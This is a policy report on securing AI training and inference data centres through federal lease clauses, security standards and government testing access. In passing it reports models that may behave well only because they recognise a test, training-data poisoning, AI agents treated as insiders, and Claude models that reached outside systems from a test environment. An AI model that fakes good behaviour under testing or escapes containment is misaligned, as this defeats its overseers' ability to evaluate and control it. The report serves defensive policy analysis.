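*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a more detailed account of what is missing. It compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, and that many of their requirements still apply. But several of the standards' assumptions don't hold for a training cluster.

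One assumption is that security staff can inspect traffic as it moves. In an ordinary data center, they place firewalls and monitoring equipment at the network's outer edge and between its internal sections. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is internal, because thousands of chips each work on part of the problem and constantly combine their results. Their networks often let one machine read or write another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system to avoid delay. A firewall in the middle of this traffic would slow the whole training run, and the Foundation notes that the usual inspection points "simply don't exist" there. An intruder who gets inside can therefore move data between machines with less risk of detection.

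A contract that required inspection of all internal traffic would probably be unworkable. It makes more sense to control the traffic leaving a training cluster, because there is much less of it.

The second weakness is in the equipment administrators use to run the cluster. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets an administrator restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what it does. The controllers share a management network, and an attacker who breaks into that network could take over machines across the cluster. The Foundation recommends isolating this network, giving it the strictest protection in the building, and vetting the companies that supply the firmware.

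Checkpoints create a third problem. Hardware in a frontier cluster fails every day and sometimes every hour, so the software regularly saves the state of the model. After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint and the company doesn't lose weeks of work. But each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the unfinished model. Engineers may think of it as a routine backup, and existing standards do not adequately cover who should have access to it. Intruders have already reached unfinished models, at Fireworks AI in October 2026.

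The Foundation also points out that operators may be reluctant to respond to an attack, because containing an intruder can mean stopping a training run and leaving expensive hardware idle. A contract could help by specifying in advance when the operator must stop the run.

Its main recommendation is to start with the SP 800-53 requirements for high-impact systems and add an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to training clusters. This seems the quickest way to get a usable standard, since assessors already know SP 800-53. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests a similar progression, from a baseline of current best practice to protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then use the standard in procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.

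### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST has begun work on such a standard. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into four zones and sets out the main threats and some possible solutions.

| Zone | What happens there | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chips train models and run them for users | A later user of a shared chip reads data left in its memory |
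| Data storage | Training data, models and checkpoints are kept for fast access | An intruder steals weights or corrupts training data |
| Access | Users and administrators log in, and requests and data enter and leave | A rival sends huge numbers of questions to copy a model's abilities |
| Management | Administrators configure the machines, and security staff watch for attacks | An attacker takes over the management controllers |

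The zones let the parties to a contract specify which machines a requirement covers. For instance, a clause about outgoing data applies to the access zone, and one about checkpoints applies to the storage zone.

Guo and Tomlinson describe more than a dozen threats, several of which come from how companies now build and share these data centers. A developer that trains one model across several sites has to connect the sites over long distances, where attackers could intercept the traffic. When several customers share a data center, each has to trust the others and the operator. The customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from any of them.

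Other threats come from suppliers and insiders. Attackers can hide malicious code in software that developers download, as happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. Employees and contractors can abuse their access, and the draft also counts AI agents as possible insiders because they act on their own inside the system. Some firmware attacks survive even when an administrator replaces the hard drive and reinstalls the operating system.

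For the access zone, Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording users' requests and the model's answers so that staff can detect attempts to copy the model by questioning it. They also suggest that some high-security data centers could limit how fast data enters and leaves. They recommend a "zero trust" approach, in which the system continuously checks every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside. They also recommend that a person give final approval for actions with serious consequences, such as putting a model into use.

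They also recommend two kinds of hardware protection. A hardware root of trust is a tamper-resistant component that checks a machine's software before it starts, which helps protect against firmware attacks. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, so that even the data center's operator cannot read it. Confidential computing could be particularly valuable on federal land, where the tenant may not be the AI developer.

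However, a contract could not rely on SP 800-239 alone, because it covers only the computing environment. The draft leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. These are large omissions, because a thief could carry model weights out on a drive or bribe a technician to get them. The draft discusses supply-chain and insider threats but does not set out how to screen suppliers or employees.

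The draft of SP 800-239 is also an analysis, with no numbered requirements and no pass mark. For example, it suggests limiting outgoing data but gives no figure, and it doesn't specify how strong an attacker a data center must withstand. If a lease required a tenant to "comply with SP 800-239", an assessor would have very little to test. Guo and Tomlinson themselves call their recommendations basic and write that established standards for AI data center security are lacking.

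The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version could be incorporated into federal contracts, as SP 800-53 was. The firm also noted that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared among operators, customers and model owners, but places most of the emphasis on operators. A federal lease could easily do the same, since the operator signs it and the AI developer may not.

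NIST's work on supercomputers suggests how the draft might become usable in a contract. NIST published a threat analysis of supercomputers in 2024, then developed an overlay with other agencies, national laboratories, industry and universities. Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on both documents when they write guidelines for AI data centers.

### After the comment period

NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25, according to Guo and Tomlinson's publication page. As of early December, it does not appear to have released a final version or the comments it received. Ten weeks is a short time to revise a technical document, so this alone does not suggest a problem. NIST does not seem to have released the related guidance on buildings, power and staff either.

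NIST has issued other security drafts that people might mistake for a follow-up to SP 800-239. In November, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and defines terms for them. NIST also released a draft revision of its guide to operational technology, the equipment that controls physical systems such as power and cooling. That guide could help data center operators, but nothing in its announcement links it to SP 800-239.

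The final version may be hard to find because the government has changed its term for AI. On September 29, President Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An October press release from the NSA (2026) refers to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is presumably CAISI under a new name. A contract should therefore identify a NIST standard by its number and date as well as its title.

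### RAND's SL3 standard

RAND warned in 2024 that its lists of measures were not a compliance regime, but it has since worked on a standard for one of the five levels. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). In the same session, Tomlinson presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" for CAISI. Other sessions covered buildings, staff and supply chains, so NIST was at least gathering advice on the subjects that SP 800-239 leaves out.

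RAND does not appear to have published its SL3 standard, and a contract cannot sensibly require a company to meet a standard that outsiders cannot read. By contrast, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first version of a standard for SL5, the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

A published SL3 standard would be valuable even though SL3 is not meant to stop attacks by governments. It would give assessors definite requirements to test, and the government could apply it to companies that lag behind the leaders. How much the leaders would have to improve to meet it depends on how secure they already are.

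### How secure are companies now?

The available estimates put most leading developers at around SL3. In the talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, and also suggested that governments tie cheaper power to reaching a given security level.

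*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay, describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The *Financial Times* report of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level.

These accounts agree fairly well, but none is a published audit. The people making the estimates may have talked to one another or relied on the same few sources. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack practices that are normal in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

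Most likely, the leading companies are near SL3 and nobody outside them can say which requirements they still fail. A contract that required only "SL3" could therefore lead to a long dispute over whether a company had met it. Requiring particular measures that an assessor can test would be safer.

### A clause that an assessor could check

An agency leasing land for a data center that will train frontier models could name FedRAMP High as the general standard in the lease and add specific clauses where that standard falls short. The example clause below limits how quickly anyone can copy a model out over the network, an idea that Guo and Tomlinson mention for high-security data centers. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

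| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Asset covered | The weights and checkpoints of every frontier model that the developer trains at the site, including backups |
| Control | The developer keeps these files only on systems whose outgoing network traffic, taken together, cannot exceed 10 megabits per second. Two named employees must approve any transfer of a model by another route |
| Evidence | A diagram of every outside connection, the settings of the equipment that enforces the limit, records of all approved transfers, and a test in which the assessor tries to send out a large dummy file |
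| Assessor | An independent firm that the agency chooses and the developer pays. The agency may repeat the test without notice |
| Deadline | The developer must pass before it loads a covered model, and every six months after that. If it fails, it has 14 days to fix the problem, after which training stops until it passes |

The limit works because models are very large. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. A thief who first compressed the model to half a byte per weight could copy it in less than five days, though compression would probably reduce its quality somewhat. An agency that considered five days too short would have to set a lower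 limit.

The definition of the asset matters as much as the number. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own computers, including laptops. Under this clause, the developer would have to move those copies to the protected systems. Naming checkpoints and backups prevents a company from arguing that only the finished model is covered.

If the developer trains across several sites, the clause would have to treat the sites as one protected system, because the links between them carry far more data than such a low limit would allow. The contract would then need to require separately that those links be encrypted.

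The clause would not suit a data center that serves millions of customers, because such a center sends out much more than 10 megabits per second. Once the two employees approve a copy for use elsewhere, another clause has to protect it there. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it would do little to prevent the theft of research ideas. Thiergart notes that a valuable training method can be a few lines of code, which would leave the building in a fraction of a second. A complete contract would need several clauses like this one, including one for the management controllers.

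Choosing an assessor is difficult. FedRAMP already has independent assessors, but they may have little experience with AI clusters. The sample clause lets the agency choose the assessor because the developer would prefer a lenient one. A separate RAND report on compliance describes several other arrangements, including a government program that authorizes developers for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies its members. The government program would suit a lease better, because the government is already a party to the lease. A consortium might find experts sooner, but its members would set the test for one another.

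Both the operator and the AI developer should sign the clause, because the operator controls the network connections and the developer decides who can copy the model. If only the operator signed, the agency could punish it, possibly an investment firm, for its customer's carelessness.

The threat to stop training gives the developer a strong reason to comply. At IFP's figure of $11,250 per chip per year, a cluster of 100,000 chips loses about $3 million of hardware value each day it sits idle. If the lease specifies the consequence, officials also do not have to decide, under pressure from an important tenant, whether a failure is serious enough to act on.

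## Could a contract require protection against the most capable states?

Limiting a cluster's outgoing traffic slows a thief down, but a foreign intelligence service can also bribe a technician, tamper with a chip before delivery or pick up the radio signals that computers give off. SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, means withstanding a capable state that tries all of these. A contract could not sensibly require SL5 today, because the standard is unfinished and no known facility meets it. It could more reasonably require a building that the company can upgrade to SL5 later.

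### What the SL5 standard contains

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard aims for security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, which is well short of a guarantee. They intend it mainly for a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself, since its models may be worth more used inside the company than sold as a product.

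The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a NIST catalog in which many entries contain blanks for each organization to fill in. One entry, for example, restricts who may enter a facility unescorted but lets the organization choose the qualification. The overlay fills that blank with the highest of its own five vetting levels and adds that two authorized people must be present at all times. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore see what SL5 would add.

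Version 0.1 covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. The full standard will add these measures to the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold classified data.

| Area | Main requirements | Why they take years |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Sealed rooms built to the intelligence agencies' rules for secret material, with double-door entrances, alarms and shielding against stray radio signals | Builders have to design the shielding into the structure |
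| Network | No connection to any outside network; weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing data | The cap affects where and how a company can train |
| AI chips | Chips that resist tampering, run only approved code and keep their memory closed to the computer they sit in | Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalize a design |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and two-person approval for sensitive operations | A company needs a vetting program and enough people who have passed it |
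| Suppliers | An inventory of suppliers, physical inspection of parts, and more than one source where possible | Changing suppliers late delays construction |

The chip requirements may be the hardest for a company to promise to meet. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor controls the AI chips and can normally read their memory, so an intruder who takes over that processor can reach the weights. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that can block this access. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but it depends on the general-purpose processor, and commercial designs of this kind are not meant to stop someone who physically attacks the hardware. A developer that signed a contract for SL5 would be promising to use chips that its supplier may not sell.

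Staff vetting has a similar limit, because private employers lack the government's powers to investigate people. The draft instead uses a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in, plus interviews for the top two levels. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state and suggest that companies may need government help, which NSPM-11 now offers to those that volunteer. Repairs would also be awkward, because each technician would need the top vetting level or an escort who has it.

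The network rules could change how companies train models. Each weight enclave must be inside a single facility, and enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly. Any transfer above the data cap must travel on encrypted drives. A company that cannot get enough electricity in one place would normally spread a training run across several sites, but according to the draft, this might be infeasible under its rules. SL5 would therefore make a single site with several gigawatts of power more valuable. The government would have more bargaining power if it could offer such a site, but without one, the security requirement would be much harder for companies to accept.

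### The timetable and the gaps

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They would prepare the parts that take longest now and switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months.

Even if the Task Force meets these dates, SL5 could arrive too late for its main purpose. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive suggested in a January 2026 essay that AI might build its own successors within one or two years. The Task Force thinks that on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research.

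The draft is also hard to enforce as a contract. It requires a cap on data leaving the enclave but doesn't specify the amount, and it lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. A tenant that promised to follow version 0.1 could therefore set its own cap and accredit its own building. An agency could fix both problems by specifying the cap in the contract and sending its own inspectors, as the government does for rooms that hold classified information.

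Other gaps would remain because nobody has solved the underlying problems. Training requires large amounts of outside data, and an attacker can hide material in it that corrupts the model. The draft requires companies to screen this data in a separate area, but according to the draft, even the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. It is also unclear whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

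The draft still has some credibility in the industry. Security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did a former NSA cybersecurity director, though according to the acknowledgments, contributors may not endorse all of it. Thiergart also presented the overlay at NIST's July 2026 workshop on data center security, but NIST does not appear to have adopted it.

### Why it is easier to secure a model that has finished training

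RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not achievable at the time. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 facility that it said companies or governments could already build with proven technologies. But this facility would only do inference, the work of running a trained model to answer questions.

Inference is easier to protect than training because an inference facility can load one model and one set of programs, then lock both. In a training cluster, researchers keep rewriting the code, new data keeps arriving and the software regularly saves checkpoints. Under the SL5 draft, engineers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and each change would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it went in. These rules would heavily burden a research team.

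RAND's design has three main elements:

- *Strict partitioning* divides the system into separate parts, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others.
- *Data diodes* are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. With separate links for questions and answers, an attacker outside cannot hold an ordinary two-way session with a machine inside.
- *Formally verified protocols* govern what passes between the parts. Engineers prove mathematically that the protocol does what its specification says, which rules out many software flaws but does not help if the specification itself is wrong.

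An outbound diode still lets data leave, so the amount matters too. An inference facility's outbound traffic can be tiny compared with the size of the model. If 1,000 government analysts each received 40 words a second all day, their answers would total about 0.2 megabytes per second. A thief who took over that entire channel would need nearly four months to copy a two-terabyte model. People read more slowly than 40 words a second, so the real limit could be much lower.

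This level of security makes a data center much less convenient to use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists the choices behind its design for protecting an AI data center from a state: fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries, very few people on site, and users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects; a company could not run a popular chatbot this way. RAND's summary of the design gives no cost or performance figures, so an agency cannot yet say how much it would be asking a company to spend.

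Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". If they are right, their conclusion is a problem for any contract that lets a company build an ordinary site and secure it afterwards. It also conflicts with the SL5 draft, which adds controls to a general catalog, although the draft calls for major changes to the building and the chips too.

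An inference facility also leaves the site where the company trained the model as exposed as before.

### Should the government build it instead?

Nevo's 2025 proposal avoids asking a private company to promise something nobody has done. It has three stages.

1. CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. They would look for existing buildings to convert and work out the construction requirements, legal powers and operating arrangements.
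2. Defense or Energy would fund small pilots that run models but do not train them from scratch. The pilots would test security technology and train staff. They could also take in a model that turned out, after training, to be too important to leave at an ordinary site.
3. The government would then build its own full-scale facilities, for tens of billions of dollars.

The government has several advantages over a private developer in defending against the most capable states. It can do full background investigations and use NSA-certified encryption devices, which are generally available only to agencies and their contractors. Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins, which commercial testers can't imitate.

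The plan's small scale is a weakness. Brookfield's planned complex at Paducah would cost $100 billion, including its power supply, for 1.8 gigawatts of data center capacity. At that price, $30 billion would buy about half a gigawatt, before any extra spending on security. Anthropic expected a single training run in 2028 to need 5 gigawatts. Nevo's facilities could run important models and perhaps train specialized ones, but the largest commercial training runs would probably still take place elsewhere.

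A requirement on private developers would cover the sites where they train, without the public paying for the buildings. But a developer would have to buy chips that may not exist, vet staff without the government's powers and absorb an unknown cost. It would do this only in return for a very large benefit or if the law required it.

The two approaches can work together. Nevo expects companies could use the techniques the government develops, and leaves open whether the government should later require them, pay for them or simply offer them. A pilot would show what SL5 costs and how much it slows people down, and an agency needs both figures before it can write a fair requirement into a lease.

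### Does any facility meet SL5 now?

In 2025, a contract could not have required protection against the most capable states. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that reached much the same conclusion about data centers and AI companies.

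As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have announced a working SL5 facility for frontier models. In August, RAND was still recommending detailed design and prototypes. An intelligence agency might have a secret facility that comes close, but a commercial tenant could not copy it or cite it as proof that the requirement is reasonable.

The sites now under construction may not meet such a requirement. IAPS warned that AI data centers were not on track to resist capable states, and said that much of their security depends on decisions companies make during planning and construction. Once an ordinary data center opens, someone may therefore have to convert it later at great expense or give up on it.

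### What a secure building cannot protect

Even a perfect SL5 building would not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A limit on outgoing data does little to stop this, because text takes up little space. The sample clause's 10-megabit limit would still allow about 800 million words of answers an hour.

The SL5 draft treats a model's outputs as something to protect, and its network has no outside connection, so outsiders could not query a model held there. That works while the company uses the model only for its own research, but to sell access it has to run a copy on a system that customers can reach. A contract would need separate terms for that copy, such as checks on who opens accounts and monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries. These terms would make it harder for a rival to train its own model on the outputs, which is called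 distillation, but a rival can spread its queries across many accounts.

A rival can also learn how to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect training methods and design know-how. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind could steal the latest methods and reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. This would save it more than stealing a single model that it could not improve.

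Methods are much harder to protect than weights because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer can accidentally reveal an important idea at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain methods. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

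Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for methods, to accompany the five for weights. The first two are mostly good security practice. At the top two, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and divide them into groups that cannot discuss their work with one another. The team expects this to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does.

A lease for a data center is a poor place for such rules, since most of the researchers work somewhere else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company could reasonably aim for stronger protection of its weights than of its methods, and a contract could require the same. The government should then be clear that strong protection for weights denies a rival a finished model, and may delay it by months or years, but does not stop it from learning how to make one.

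### Attackers are improving too

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop, so reaching a level requires different measures as attackers improve. Attackers have improved quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

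By December two OpenAI models had passed a harder test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network was better defended and had no deliberately planted way in, but both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

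The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The network also simulated a company's, rather than an isolated enclave with shielded walls. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. So these results do not show that AI can defeat SL5.

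They are more worrying for the levels below it. Those levels rest partly on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, so most groups can't mount an advanced operation and even a state has to choose its targets. If software can do much of the work for $50, a criminal group may be able to attempt what once took a government team. Defenses that could keep every criminal out of a data center in 2024 might no longer do so in 2027.

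Real attacks have so far been less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but all of them exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One of the agency's senior officials thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That could change. Nevo wants the government to develop tools that audit and rewrite the software AI companies depend on, and AI might make that work much cheaper.

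A contract should not lock in a list of security measures for the length of a lease, which can be 50 years. The agency could require a new attack test every year, using the best AI models available, and make the tenant fix any weaknesses found. It should also prioritize measures that do not depend on flawless software. For example, a slow physical connection would prevent even a highly skilled intruder from sending a terabyte through it in an afternoon.

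### Requiring SL5 now, or a building that can reach it

If a lease required SL5 from the first day, an honest company would have to refuse it, while a less careful one might sign, expecting that nobody could check. A requirement to build the site so that it can be upgraded later is easier to meet and to inspect, because it covers features that exist when construction ends.

| Before construction ends | Later, when the agency calls for SL5 |
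|---|---|
| Reserve a separate hall with room for sealed, shielded rooms and guarded entrances | Disconnect the hall from outside networks |
| Install separate cabling, power and cooling for that hall | Switch on the data cap and lock the software |
| Record the origin of important equipment and inspect it on delivery | Inspect it again and replace anything suspect |
| Start vetting the staff who would work there | Limit entry to people who have passed the highest level |
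| Ask chipmakers for the missing security features | Install chips that have them |

Reserving one hall is more realistic than converting a whole campus, given Comer and Young's doubts about adding controls to general-purpose sites. The hall could serve ordinary customers until the government or the company needed it. It would probably be suitable for running a dangerous model sooner than for training one.

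Chips are the weak point of this plan. A company can build shielded rooms in 2027 and leave them half empty, but it can't add security features to chips it has already installed. If the agency called for SL5 in 2029, the company might have to replace working chips early, so the contract should settle in advance who pays for the replacements. It should also cover lost income. By IFP's figures, 100,000 chips left idle for a full six-month conversion would lose about $560 million in value.

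Buying trustworthy equipment can also conflict with the company's goal of getting power sooner. China makes most of the world's supply of generators, transformers and other important data center components, according to the report that TIME described. If the lease rules out Chinese equipment, the company may wait longer for power, unless the government can move it up the queue for parts made elsewhere.

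The decision to upgrade has to come early, because a six-month conversion that starts after a model proves dangerous gives a thief six months to steal it. The contract could tie the decision to something the company knows beforehand, such as a plan to train a model that it expects to automate much of the company's research. It could also require a yearly rehearsal in which the company disconnects the reserved hall for a week and shows that a model inside still works. Otherwise the government may find out only in an emergency that the building can't be converted.

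## Could a contract require government testing and reporting?

Even if nobody can steal a model, the government may not know what it can do. A model that can help someone plan a biological attack is still dangerous if customers can misuse it or the company loses control of it. Biden's order would have required tenants to agree to joint evaluations, and an agency could write a more specific version of that requirement into a lease today. But several leading companies already let the government test some of their models voluntarily, so a contract is worthwhile only if it covers models that voluntary testing misses or secures tests that a company could otherwise refuse.

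### What a tester can see

Evaluation access is the access a government body needs to test a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. It ranges from using the model as any customer would to examining its weights closely.

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | Ask questions as a customer would, and try to trick the model into harmful answers | Whether a model that refuses could have answered |
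| A version without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when nothing blocks it | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further on a subject such as hacking, then test it again | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Supervised access to the weights | Study the calculations inside the model as it works, and search for backdoors | Anything that today's tools for reading those calculations cannot detect |

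Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot how to make a virus more contagious, and it refuses. The model may be unable to answer, the company may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Testers can find out which by using a version without safeguards. That version is also much closer to what a thief would have, because the filters run on the company's servers and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A deal meant to guard against theft should therefore give testers access to at least this version.

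Access to the weights matters most when a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. A tester who can see inside the model can look for signs of that recognition, suppress them and run the test again. Testers could do this on the company's machines with an employee present and leave with only their results, so the government doesn't need its own copy of the weights.

### CAISI's agreements, staff and budget

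CAISI is the main civilian body that does this work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the tasks CAISI received in June 2025, including unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, tests of foreign AI systems, and voluntary agreements with companies.

CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the new agreements cover testing before release and research afterwards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) reports that the three companies would also supply versions without safeguards. On paper, CAISI already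 has more access than a customer does.

It is less clear whether CAISI, which the government now calls CAISSI, has the capacity for this work. The agency gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The agency has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

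The White House has been moving to supervise the agency more directly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, so the details may be wrong. Some critics worry that the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that the agency will gain influence and money. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has altered its findings.

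### Is any testing compulsory?

No federal rule appears to require a company to let the government test a model. The main federal program is voluntary and comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The NSA uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "trusted partners", the organizations that get it early.

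The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that excelled at biology but was poor at hacking would not count as covered. "Up to 30 days" could mean as few as three days. Officials finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Late that month, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control: the company's monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, but Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as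 "police yourselves".

Companies may find this harder to refuse than it appears. VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes delays unreleased models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, quoted a critic who called the unpublished framework a licensing regime. If it does work that way, a written contract could suit a company better than the present arrangement, because the contract would specify what officials may ask for and when they must finish.

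Executive Order 14409 does not rule out a contract that requires testing and reporting. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. But a lease condition would bind only companies that chose the site, and the agency would rely on its power to lease land, not on the order. The lease would be harder to defend if it let officials block a model's release, because that is very close to preclearance. The agency could more easily defend a rule about which models may run on the government's own land.

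### Models that never leave the company

The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a model's planned release, so it never starts if a company keeps the model for its own use. A lease could set a different starting point, which is probably the most useful thing it could add to voluntary testing.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements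 could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Staff opinion is limited evidence, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, Anthropic's response supports the main point. A company can use an internal model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, with access to systems that no customer could reach. Models can also do harm outside the company before release. Mascellino noted four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and noted similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI.

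A lease could require one test when training ends and another before the model goes into wide internal use. The lease would have to define "wide", perhaps as use by more than 100 employees, or any use in which the model changes the company's systems without a person approving each step. CAISI has already examined unreleased models through voluntary testing. But a company chooses which models to offer, and it has the least reason to offer one it never plans to sell.

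A company that relies on its newest model for research would not want to leave it idle for a month during testing. Letting a small team use the model while testers work would reduce the disruption to research, but with some risk.

### One model, three sites

Deciding which models a lease covers is hard because a developer can train and run the same model at several sites. Suppose a developer trains a model at a leased federal site from January to March, using 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It then copies the weights to its own data center and spends April and May refining the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and software rewards success. This takes another 3 × 10^25 operations and makes the model far better at hacking. In June, the company starts serving the model to customers from a third data center, rented from a cloud provider.

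If the lease covers models *trained at the site*, the government can test the March version, which cannot yet hack well, but the company could say that the June version is a new model. If the lease covers models *stored at the site*, the duty may end when the company deletes its March copy. Biden's order listed several such verbs, from "developed" to "stored", but the two sides would still have disagreed about whether it covered the June version.

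The lease could extend to "any later model that starts from these weights", which would cover this example. But the company could use distillation to pass much of the March model's ability to a new model at its private site, and this wording wouldn't cover the new model because the two would share no weights. The company could also do its most sensitive work elsewhere from the start and use the leased site for everything else, which would make the testing clause easy to obey and nearly useless.

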